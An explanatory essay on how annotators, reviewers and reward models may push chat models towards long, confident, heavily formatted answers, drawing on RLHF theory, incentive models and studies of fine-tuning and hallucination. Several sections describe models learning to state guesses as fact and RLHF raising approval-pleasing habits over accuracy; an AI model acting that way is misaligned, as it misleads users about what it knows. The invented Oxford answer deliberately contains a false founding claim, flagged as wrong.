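# How annotators' pressure to look helpful shapes the style of chat models

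## How written examples and ratings turn a text predictor into an assistant

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. Developers start with a program that can only continue a text, then train it further on example answers and on judgements about which answers are better. The finished models share a recognisable style, and their answers are often long, confident and organised as bulleted lists under bold headings. This style may come from the people who wrote the examples. Reviewers scored their work, often in a hurry, and polish is easier to spot quickly than accuracy. The writers may have learned to favour polish, and the models may have copied them.

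### From continuing a text to answering a question

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

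A base model is trained only to predict text, and nothing in that training marks a question as something to answer. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the early public case of using both written examples and ratings to turn a base model into an assistant. It reports a similar failure in the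 base model, GPT-3. When asked what a list in some computer code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. A base model may well have the knowledge, but it lacks the habit of answering.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that habit. It uses demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a written answer for the model to reproduce. To the prompt "Who built the Statue of Liberty?" a demonstrator might write that Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it and Gustave Eiffel engineered its iron frame. Developers add markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and then go on training with the same objective as before, next-token prediction. Training tries to make this quantity small:

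$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the answer's *t*-th token, and *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The sum usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Each answer token adds one equally weighted term, whether it is a bullet mark, the word "definitely" or a date, and no term depends on whether the date is right.

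Training on written examples changes a model's replies quickly. One of Lambert's exercises trains a small base model, with one billion parameters, on human-written examples from a dataset called No Robots and prints its replies to the same prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled turn markers. After a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops. So learning from demonstrations doesn't in itself make a model long-winded, and whether it does depends on what the demonstrators wrote.

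### How ratings enter

Writing a good answer is slow, and saying which of two answers is better is usually faster. The next stage relies on this. Raters look at two or more of the model's own answers to one prompt and pick the best or put them in order. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, *r*. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two such numbers into a prediction:

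$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point above answer B, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time; with a two-point gap, it predicts 88%. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, not the rater's reason for choosing. A choice made for accuracy leaves the same record as one made because an answer looked more thorough, and the reward model will learn to rely on whatever features of the text best predict the choices.

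In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model, because the reward model only approximates people's judgement and the chat model can raise its score in ways nobody intended. SFT moves the model token by token towards one given answer, whereas RLHF works on the whole response and also teaches the model what to avoid. Lambert thinks RLHF lengthens answers for a fairly simple reason: average users often prefer a long, complete answer to a terse one, since the long one can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly.

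Current practice differs from this outline in two ways. Developers now add another kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. And according to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing in SFT, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, though the leading laboratories still value human ratings highly. If earlier human writers did have bad habits, new models may be learning them from other models' text.

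### The people who write and the people who judge

Demonstrators in this pipeline write answers, raters judge the models' answers, and reviewers judge the demonstrators' answers. The reviewers' scores affect a demonstrator's pay, standing or chance of further work.

The same person may both write and rate responses. Outlier, a platform through which Scale AI recruits annotators, has advertised a single role that covers assessing AI-generated writing, reviewing other writers' work and composing original responses. An annotator who both writes and reviews responses knows firsthand what a tired reviewer lets through.

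Employers can start scoring annotators before hiring them. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates write trial demonstrations, graded these from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. Scoring can also affect pay after hiring. Outlier's website offers "competitive pay + quality-based rewards", so a worker's income depends partly on someone else's judgment of quality.

The time raters have varies. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist interviewed by Nieman Lab, described working mostly in 30-minute blocks, reading real chat histories and rating the model's responses against a rubric. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report on workers who rate Google's models. One of them said her limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more. This is one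 rater's account, and she was judging a model's answers, not a colleague's. But people who review demonstrations have much the same job of reading, checking and scoring, so time pressure probably affects them too.

### One question, two answers

An invented example makes the pressure easier to see. Suppose the prompt is "When was the University of Oxford founded?" One demonstrator writes:

> Nobody knows exactly. Some teaching was going on in Oxford by about 1096, and it grew quickly from 1167, but the university has no single founding date.

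Another writes:

> **The Founding of the University of Oxford**
>
> Great question! King Henry II founded the University of Oxford in 1167. Here are the key facts:
>
> - **Founder:** King Henry II of England
> - **Date:** 1167
> - **Background:** Henry had barred English students from attending the University of Paris
> - **Structure:** Students and teachers later organised themselves into colleges
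> - **Significance:** Oxford is the oldest university in the English-speaking world
>
> In short, Oxford has been a centre of learning ever since Henry II founded it in 1167.

The short answer is correct. The long one contains an error, because Henry did not found the university and teaching there had begun at least seventy years before 1167. The rest of it is mostly fine.

A reviewer might have only a few minutes left on the timer to compare the two answers. The short one takes seconds to read and opens with an admission of ignorance. The reviewer can't tell from the text whether the writer looked into the matter or couldn't be bothered, and would need to look up the history to find out that the hedge is right. The long answer gives a date, a name and a reason in order, so it looks as if the writer put in effort. Its error isn't obvious, and a quick search might even seem to confirm it,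 because accounts of the period do mention Henry II, Oxford and 1167 together.

The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes this kind of job as editorial work, that is, judging whether a text is clear, accurate, well structured and natural. Accuracy is the odd one out in that list. A reviewer can assess the rest by reading, but has to leave the page to assess accuracy, and when time runs short that is the likeliest thing to go. (A reviewer who happened to know some medieval history would mark the long answer down at once, and a project can tell its reviewers to penalise padding.)

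### Four habits, and when they help

The long Oxford answer shows four habits: needless length, a confident tone, missing hedges and excess formatting. Each is a useful trait taken too far, so deciding where it becomes a fault takes some care.

Words are needless when cutting them would remove nothing the reader asked for or needs. Many long answers are justified by this standard. Someone who asks how to differentiate the sine function probably wants the reasoning along with the result. Lambert shows a one-sentence answer about sleeping better next to a much longer one, and the longer one gives more help, such as advice to keep the same waking time at weekends and to see a clinician if the trouble persists. In the Oxford answer, however, the last sentence repeats the first and the line about colleges answers a question nobody asked, so they only make it look as if more work went into the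 answer.

A confident tone comes from flat assertions and words like "clearly". It helps readers when the evidence is strong, but it is only for show if the writer sounds equally confident after checking and after guessing. Ouyang and colleagues printed a reply in which InstructGPT, asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, first said the outcome was impossible to predict accurately. It then discussed the ball's size, weight and density before allowing that the pumpkin might be obliterated. They suspected that raters had rewarded this sort of caution because the project's instructions had told them to value it. Pressure from reviewers therefore need not always make a model sound more confident.

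A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain. An answer can be modest and friendly in tone but fail to hedge an uncertain claim, for example by stating a disputed date as settled. Omitting a hedge helps the reader if the doubt is too slight to change what they would think or do. In the Oxford example, the doubt is most of the answer, so omitting it makes the answer false. Hedges can also make an answer sound careful without making it more accurate. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there was "no clear answer" and reported what "some experts believe", but it did not challenge the absurd premise.

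Formatting is excessive when headings, bullets and bold type divide material that has no real parts. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and a table helps someone comparing prices. The Oxford bullets waste space and, worse, lead to a mistake, because a line labelled "Founder" needs a name after it and Oxford has no founder.

### Style and capability

All four habits belong to style, which covers length, tone, layout, word choice and the degree of hedging. Capability is what a model can get right on tasks with checkable answers. Style and capability can vary independently. The short, plain answer "Henry II founded it in 1167" is just as wrong as the bulleted version, and the true history would be just as accurate under bold headings. Hedging is harder to classify, because to hedge in the right places a model must be able to tell, to some extent, which of its claims are doubtful,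 and that seems closer to capability than to style.

Researchers disagree about how much later training affects a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that its training procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a stronger claim, that later training mostly selects the format of answers. Lambert thinks the hypothesis reflects a period of light fine-tuning and fits poorly now that reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the computing power.

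The explanation that starts from hurried reviewers rests on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong. It assumes that demonstrators write long, confident, unhedged and heavily formatted answers because of how reviewers judge them, but they may have other reasons, or may not write that way much at all. It also assumes that models pick up these habits from the answers they train on, but the habits may mostly come later, from raters and the reward model. A model trained on answers like the long one about Oxford may also learn more than style, such as some of the writer's knowledge or a tendency to state things it has no grounds for.

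## Theory: what the demonstrator is rewarded for and what the model copies

Blaming hurried reviewers for the style of chat models assumes that demonstrators respond to what reviewers reward and that models copy what demonstrators write. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered an employer (the principal) who can measure only part of a worker's (the agent's) job. The worker has limited time and attention, so a bonus for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill the tested skills and do less to encourage curiosity. This effect helps explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good, objective measure of output and its staff would respond to a bonus.

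A demonstrator's job has a similar problem, because reviewers can judge polish more easily than accuracy.

### Thirty minutes to write an answer

Imagine a demonstrator who has 30 minutes per answer and spends *a* minutes on polish and *t* minutes on checking facts. The reviewer gives this score:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{a} + v\sqrt{t}$$

The square roots mean that each extra minute on either activity adds less than the one before. The number *v* is how well the reviewer detects accuracy. At *v* = 1 the reviewer notices accuracy as readily as polish, and at *v* = 0 the reviewer doesn't notice accuracy at all.

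The best split is the one where moving a moment from polish to checking no longer changes the score. An extra minute of polish adds about 1/(2√*a*), and an extra minute of checking adds about *v*/(2√*t*). Setting these equal gives

$$t = v^2 a$$

With *v* = 1, the demonstrator spends 15 minutes each on checking and polish. With *v* = 0.3, the demonstrator spends only about 2.5 of the 30 minutes on checking and the rest on polish. A demonstrator who still checks for 15 minutes scores about 5.0 instead of 5.7.

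Because *v* is squared, demonstrators still have a strong incentive to polish even when the reviewer is moderately good. At *v* = 0.5, they check for only 6 minutes of the half hour. The formula also suggests that a project should spend extra money on reviewers' time rather than demonstrators' time. If demonstrators get an hour instead of half an hour and *v* stays at 0.3, they check for about 5 minutes. If they keep the half hour but reviewers get enough time to double *v* to 0.6, they check for about 8.

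A similar calculation applies to hedges. Suppose a demonstrator is 70% sure of a date. The reviewer deducts 10 points for an error he catches and 1 point for a hedge, because the hedge makes the answer look less sure, but deducts nothing more if a hedged date is wrong. If he catches every error, stating the date flatly loses 3 points on average, so hedging loses fewer points. If he catches three errors in ten, the flat statement loses only 0.9 points on average, slightly less than the hedge. The catch rate may also depend on the wording, since experiments suggest that raters miss more errors in assertive text.

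### What would change the split

The half-hour model assumes that demonstrators care only about the score and know roughly what reviewers notice. It also treats polishing and checking as separate activities, though they overlap somewhat. Looking up a date may turn up a detail that makes the answer richer, and rewriting a clumsy sentence may expose a mistake in it.

A more serious gap is that the model doesn't define polish. If reviewers dislike padding, a demonstrator might spend 27 minutes cutting and produce an answer that is short, elegant and possibly wrong. The incentive explains why accuracy might suffer, but explaining length and bullet points also requires evidence that reviewers like them.

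Some demonstrators care about being right whether or not anyone notices. To include this, let *b* be the weight a demonstrator puts on the score and *h* the weight on accuracy for its own sake, so that she tries to maximise

$$b(\sqrt{a} + v\sqrt{t}) + h\sqrt{t}$$

The best split becomes *t* = (*v* + *h*/*b*)²*a*. With *v* = 0.3, *h* = 0.7 and *b* = 1, she checks for 15 minutes, as she would under a perfect reviewer. If the project doubles the bonus for a good score, so that *b* = 2, she checks for only about 9. The bigger bonus has made a conscientious person less careful, which is the multitask result on a small scale. A fixed wage avoids that, but it gives someone without her conscience little reason to do either part well.

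An expert demonstrator may score best by not checking his answer at all. If he already knows as much about the topic as 10 minutes of checking would teach, √*t* in the original score becomes √(*t* + 10), and at *v* = 0.3 his best plan is to spend the full half hour on polish. His answer will still tend to be more accurate than a novice's, so hiring expert demonstrators raises accuracy even though they have the same incentive to polish. Expert reviewers weaken that incentive by raising *v*.

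Projects can also include test prompts for which they already have a verified answer. Suppose one prompt in five is a test on which the reviewer detects accuracy perfectly, and demonstrators can't tell which prompts are tests. The average *v* then rises from 0.3 to 0.44, and demonstrators check every answer for nearly 5 minutes. If they can tell, they will check their answers to the test prompts and treat the other prompts as before.

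### Models of annotator monitoring

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) modelled such tests for AI training data in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. In their model, a company pays each annotator a base wage, plus a bonus for passing a test based on *n* inspected items. The company sees the items but not how committed the annotator was. They treat the quality of each written answer as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the annotator's commitment.

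Annotators adjust their commitment in response to the test. Someone comfortably above the pass mark can ease off and still expect the bonus, so people drift down towards the mark, where verdicts are hardest to get right. As the number of inspected items *n* grows, the variance of the verdict therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). If commitment were fixed, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially. Going from 25 inspected items to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants.

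The theory implies that golden questions, which are hidden test items, should have an unambiguous answer and look like the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues tried this with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, who chose between pairs of answers. Some annotators got golden questions that resembled the other items, and others got obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The disguised questions better separated annotators who were accurate on the remaining items from those who weren't. They are therefore useful for deciding whom to pay, but the result is weaker evidence that they made anyone more careful.

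The researchers chose the golden questions with a reward model, keeping the pairs where it was most confident about which answer people would prefer. For the most confident tenth of pairs, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined. But if raters tend to prefer long answers, a reward model trained on their choices will be most confident where one answer is much longer, and raters tested on those pairs could be paid for sharing the bias. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which would help if the experts look things up.

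The obvious alternative is to have an expert redo some of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many items the expert would have to check when annotators choose between pairs. In their model, an annotator judges some share of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. On three of four real datasets, even an idealised expert who knew exactly how the whole population would vote on each pair had to inspect 100 to 500 items to tell a careful annotator from a less careful one. They point out that if someone labels 1,000 items a week, experts would need to re-examine a few hundred of them, so the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

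One proposal is to show annotators some items twice and count how often their two choices agree. A person who is careful on 95% of items, and who has a 10% chance of guessing afresh on a repeated one, will agree with herself about 93% of the time. If she is careful on only 80%, this falls to 86%. The check is cheap and needs no expert, but it misses consistent bias, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will agree with himself every time.

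Neither paper separates polish from accuracy in the cases it works out. Each describes an annotator by a single level of commitment, so the methods suit the problem of annotators who don't try. The demonstrator in the half-hour example works hard, but on polish rather than accuracy, and a reviewer who can't detect accuracy would take him for one of the most committed people on the project.

### How approval reaches the model

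SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by copying recorded actions, without a measure of whether they achieved anything. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe imitation learning, the family that behaviour cloning belongs to, as the dominant framework for understanding how language models learn. Summed over a dataset of *N* demonstrations, the SFT loss is

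$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *y_i* is the answer someone wrote to prompt *x_i*. The loss depends on the text and on nothing else. If one demonstrator spends 15 minutes confirming a date and another guesses it, and they happen to write the same sentence, the two sentences change the model in exactly the same way.

The loss also fixes how often a habit should appear. Imagine that 70% of demonstrators answer the Oxford question with the long bulleted text and 30% with the short hedged one. If the model gives the long text a probability of *p* and the short one the rest, the average loss per demonstration is

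$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.61 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.76 at *p* = 0.9, and it is lowest at exactly *p* = 0.7. So a model that fits its data well writes the long answer about as often as the demonstrators did. (If the developer then sets it always to take the likeliest next token, it will write the long answer every time, and a majority habit becomes a universal one.)

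The reviewer's standards influence how the demonstrator spends time and words an answer. The reviewer's approval depends on the resulting text, and the demonstrator's pay depends on that approval. The text also shapes the trained model, but the approval does not directly affect it. If someone changed every review score after the answers were written, and trained on the same answers, the same model would result.

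Approval can still shape the model even if no demonstrator changes how they write, because projects often throw out work that scores badly. If half the answers are long and half are short, and reviewers pass 80% of the long ones but only 40% of the short ones, two thirds of the remaining answers will be long. Dropping demonstrators who keep scoring badly has a similar effect. In both cases, approval affects the model only by changing which texts enter the dataset.

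Written instructions, habits from school or journalism, and the prompt itself also shape what demonstrators write. Finding the same bullet points in the demonstrations and in the model's answers therefore doesn't show that reviewers caused them. To test whether they did, researchers could randomly assign demonstrators to hurried or unhurried reviewers, then train a separate model on each group's answers.

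In RLHF approval has a much shorter route. Training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{SFT}})$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, the KL term is the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and β sets its weight. The score *r* is a prediction of raters' approval, and it sits inside the objective. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on raters' choices, which leaves approval in the objective all the same.

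RLHF can produce a habit that most demonstrators never had. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If β = 0.5 and the long answer scores one point more than the short one, the odds of writing the long answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that wrote the long answer 70% of the time after SFT would write it about 95% of the time after RLHF, and one that wrote it 30% of the time would write it about 76% of the time. Finding out which stage adds the habits in practice requires evidence from released models.

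The reward model adds its own errors. Schulman's *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023) describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Raters' choices approximate quality, and the reward model's score approximates raters' choices. Raters who have no time to check facts can miss errors, which weakens the first approximation.

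### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

Copying can make a model overconfident even if every demonstrator is careful. *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) argues that miscalibration arises when demonstrators know more or less than the model that copies them. A person who knows the relevant facts seldom needs to ask about them, so a model trained to copy that person will seldom ask either, even when it lacks those facts. To imitate the person's confident actions, it has to guess the missing information and act as if it had observed it.

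Suppose demonstrators look up the founding dates of 100 universities and state them all flatly, and the base model can already recall 40 of the dates. Because the wording is the same each time, the model soon gives nearly all its probability to "was founded in". For a university it has no information about, 50 different years might be equally plausible, and at first the model can do no better than give each of them 2%. When it writes an answer, it picks one of the 50 and states it as flatly as the dates it can recall. Given 100 new questions of the same kind, it would answer about 40 correctly and guess at the other 60.

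The demonstrators in this example had checked every date and had good reason to be certain, but their text didn't show the checking, so the model copied the certainty without the grounds for it. This complicates the idea that hurried reviewers are to blame. Reviewers who caught every error would encourage more checking, which would give demonstrators better reason to write without hedging, and the model would still sound too sure. Hurried reviewers might add false statements to the data and remove some honest hedges, but the model could learn to guess confidently even if no reviewer were hurried.

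Ideally, demonstrators would state the 40 dates the model knows without hedging and hedge the other 60, but they don't know which 40 those are, and the list would differ for another base model. Gao considered giving the model all the information the demonstrator had, but thought this impractical because so much of what people rely on is implicit. He also thought any omission would go unnoticed, because the model would "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened".

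The opposite mismatch, in which the model knows more than the demonstrators, is also possible. Say the demonstrators know 40 of the dates, have no time to look anything up, and honestly hedge the other 60. If the model knows 80, then it knows at least 40 of the hedged dates, and training teaches it to sound unsure about them. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it could mislead people about what the model can do. Both errors can occur in one model, in different subjects. Large current models probably know more than a typical demonstrator about many topics, so they may learn to hedge unnecessarily. But when a stronger model writes the demonstrations, as Lambert describes, the model copying them usually knows less than the demonstrator.

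The mismatch can occur even when the person and the model have the same information. Gao imagined such a case, with a small penalty for using a calculator. If the person is better at mental arithmetic than the model, a model that copies how often the person uses the calculator will use it too rarely.

Gao expected reinforcement learning to reduce the problem, because a model that is consistently overconfident or underconfident gets less reward. In a talk in April 2023, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, also argued that behaviour cloning was not enough to prevent made-up answers and that RLHF could help. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones teaches a model to be as confident as it should be, but rewarding approval does so only if the people giving it can tell when the model is wrong.

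### Training on facts the model does not know

In the dates example, developers could keep training until the model had memorised the other 60 dates. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of doing this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, took 17 answers per set, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

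They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and those facts had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and did worse on new questions. Accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with a half-and-half mixture, and from 37.5% to 25.8% with only unknown facts. In the second case, accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

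A simple regression summarised the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. So if half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were missing from the training data, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no grounds for.

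In another run they replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then declined 41% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, and longer training no longer lowered that accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, while the model trained to answer everything got 43 right and 57 wrong. Someone who only counted correct answers would prefer the model that guesses, even though it makes far more mistakes.

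Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only short answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, and the main result held. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts first raised accuracy on other well-known facts to 93%, then lowered it by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed high.

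Their explanation, though, is that new facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar way. If the model had instead learned to answer regardless of what it knows, any unknown fact should do about the same harm. They invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, the name-like ones lowered accuracy on real locations by 39 points, while the random codes never lowered it by more than 4. After learning that Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

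This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' evidence for a learned habit of guessing but leaves Gao's argument mostly intact. Both experiments measured how often a model gave wrong answers about facts it had already learned. Gao was mainly concerned with a model's answers about things it had never learned, and a model could retain every old fact and still state every guess without hedging.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model can learn how to answer without learning new facts. When they updated only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model got 94.6% of the known training questions right but learned only 1% of the unknown facts. It kept 93.1% accuracy on other known facts, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training. In a more realistic test, they trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts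 dropped 7.4 points from its peak but finished 2.6 points below the base model, so the loss from everyday SFT may be modest.

### What a model says when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something closer to Gao's claim. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to an unfamiliar question, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. It would then give that kind of answer, as a blind guess, to any other unfamiliar question.

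In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first copy's dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. The second copy's dataset had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C.

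A second experiment used open trivia questions and three versions of the training data. One gave the true answer to every question, another gave "I don't know" for only the unfamiliar questions, and the third scattered the same number of "I don't know" answers regardless of familiarity. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers made more mistakes, while the model trained on targeted "I don't know" answers declined more often. The model trained on scattered ones declined at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

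Where hedges appear in the data matters more than how many there are. Demonstrators hedge when they are unsure, which only partly matches the gaps in what the model has learned. Obscure facts tend to be obscure for everyone, but a demonstrator may be unsure about chemistry that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. Telling demonstrators to hedge more often, regardless of what the model has learned, could therefore produce a model that hedges almost at random.

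Rewards had a similar influence. The researchers gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took off 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed more as questions became less familiar, because guessing could never score worse than declining. When "I don't know" scored 0, it learned to decline instead, which is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 60%. A reward model that scores an honest "I don't know" as badly as an error would push a chat model towards guessing.

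Kang and colleagues then tested longer writing, using short biographies and plot summaries. After ordinary SFT, answers about obscure subjects contained about as much detail as answers about famous ones, but more of it was false. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the SFT model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model had copied the amount of detail in the demonstrations, even when it lacked the facts to supply it. This suggests how learning to write long answers can lead a model to make things up.

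Reinforcement learning made the answers more accurate, but the gain depended on the reward model. Each true fact earned 2 points and each false one lost 3. A reward model trained on another chatbot's answers scored false claims about unfamiliar subjects too highly because it failed to detect the errors. Training against it raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53%. The researchers trained a more cautious reward model on answers sampled from the same base model, whose mistakes tended to be about subjects that were also unfamiliar to the reward model. Training against this second reward model raised the share to 64% for biographies and from 45% to 80% for plot summaries.

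## Records of annotation projects: instructions, review scores and the answers people wrote

If reviewers' scores affect how demonstrators write, answers should change when a project changes its scoring. The closest thing to a test of this is Aya, a volunteer project to write prompts and answers in languages that are scarce in most training data. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up. The finished dataset has 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs in 65 languages.

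### Points, peer review and longer answers

Aya's volunteers could write a new pair of prompt and answer, edit an existing one or review someone else's edit. The existing pairs included other volunteers' work and machine translations of older datasets. A new pair earned two points. An edit earned up to three, one each for rating the pair, changing the prompt and changing the answer. A public leaderboard ranked contributors by day, by week and overall, and a bot announced each day's top ten on the project's chat server. People who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions got certificates and Aya clothing.

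Under this system a careless edit earned as much as a careful one. Halfway through the project, the organisers added the Aya Score, which depended on other volunteers' opinions. A reviewer saw the old and new versions of an edited pair and rated the new one from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"), with 3 meaning no noticeable difference. New pairs got a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The score was

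$$\text{Aya Score} = \max(0,\, Q - 3)\,E + \frac{T_+}{T}\,C$$

where *E* is the number of edits someone made, *Q* is their average rating, *C* is the number of new pairs they wrote, and *T*₊/*T* is the share of their reviewed new pairs that got a thumbs up.

An editor with 100 edits gets 50 points if their average rating is 3.5, 150 if it is 4.5, and none if it is 3 or below. This rewards changes that a reviewer will notice. Three added sentences are obvious, but a reviewer who doesn't know the history may see no improvement when an editor corrects 1167 to 1096. An editor who checks a one-word answer, finds it correct and leaves it alone adds nothing to their edit count.

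The project's written guidance also favoured longer answers. It asked for correct answers in full sentences, of reasonable length and without spelling mistakes. It also encouraged editors to add detail and context, because many existing answers were a single word. A guideline accompanying the Aya Score urged volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

Singh and colleagues describe "a marked uptick" in the length of submitted answers after the score was introduced, and the number of contributions also rose. Across the project, edited answers were on average 25% longer than the versions they replaced. The increase was 40% when the earlier version was another volunteer's original work. Longer pairs of prompt and answer also tended to get more approval (a correlation of 0.27).

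Some published examples show what longer answers look like. One prompt asks, in Portuguese, for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The answer gives Salvador, then adds that the city dates from 1549, was Brazil's first capital and has a historic centre on UNESCO's World Heritage list. A French prompt asks who wrote *La Sagouine*. The answer gives Antonine Maillet and the year, then adds that she wrote many stories about the Acadians and made their history known to the world.

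### Why Aya can't settle the question

The new score and the advice to lengthen short answers were introduced at the same time, so it's unclear which of them made answers longer. Volunteers who wanted a better ranking and volunteers who were following instructions would both have written more. The organisers could have separated the two effects by introducing only the score in some languages and only the advice in others.

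The mix of contributors also kept changing. The average volunteer was active for about five days in a project that lasted a year, so many who wrote after the change had probably not written before it. Answer length also varied between languages. The average Yoruba answer was about 26 times as long as its prompt, while Japanese answers were 31% shorter than theirs. If more Yoruba speakers joined in the second half, the overall average would rise even if nobody changed how they wrote.

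The dataset might still allow a partial test. In Zulu and Sindhi, one volunteer made every contribution, so there were no peers to impress. If answers in such languages grew as much as those in other languages after the score was introduced, the advice would be the more likely cause. But with so few people, one person's change of mood could determine the result.

The 25% figure covers only answers that people chose to edit. Editors were told to look for thin answers, so the typical Aya answer may have needed less expansion. The figure also combines edits made before the new score with those made after it.

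The correlation of 0.27 between length and approval is fairly weak. If the relationship is linear, length accounts for about 7% of the variation in approval. The reviewers had also read guidelines that favoured full sentences, so they may have been applying the rules rather than their own taste. Differences between languages could also explain part of the result. If Yoruba reviewers approved more readily than Japanese ones, long answers would look more popular even if no reviewer cared about length.

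Aya also doesn't show that the longer answers were worse. Singh and colleagues compared length with approval, and they caution that a longer answer isn't necessarily a better one. The additions about Salvador are true, though someone who only wants the name of the capital doesn't need them. Additions like these were useful to the developers, who wanted models that would produce longer and more natural text in languages with little training data, because a model can't learn to write fluent Igbo from one-word answers.

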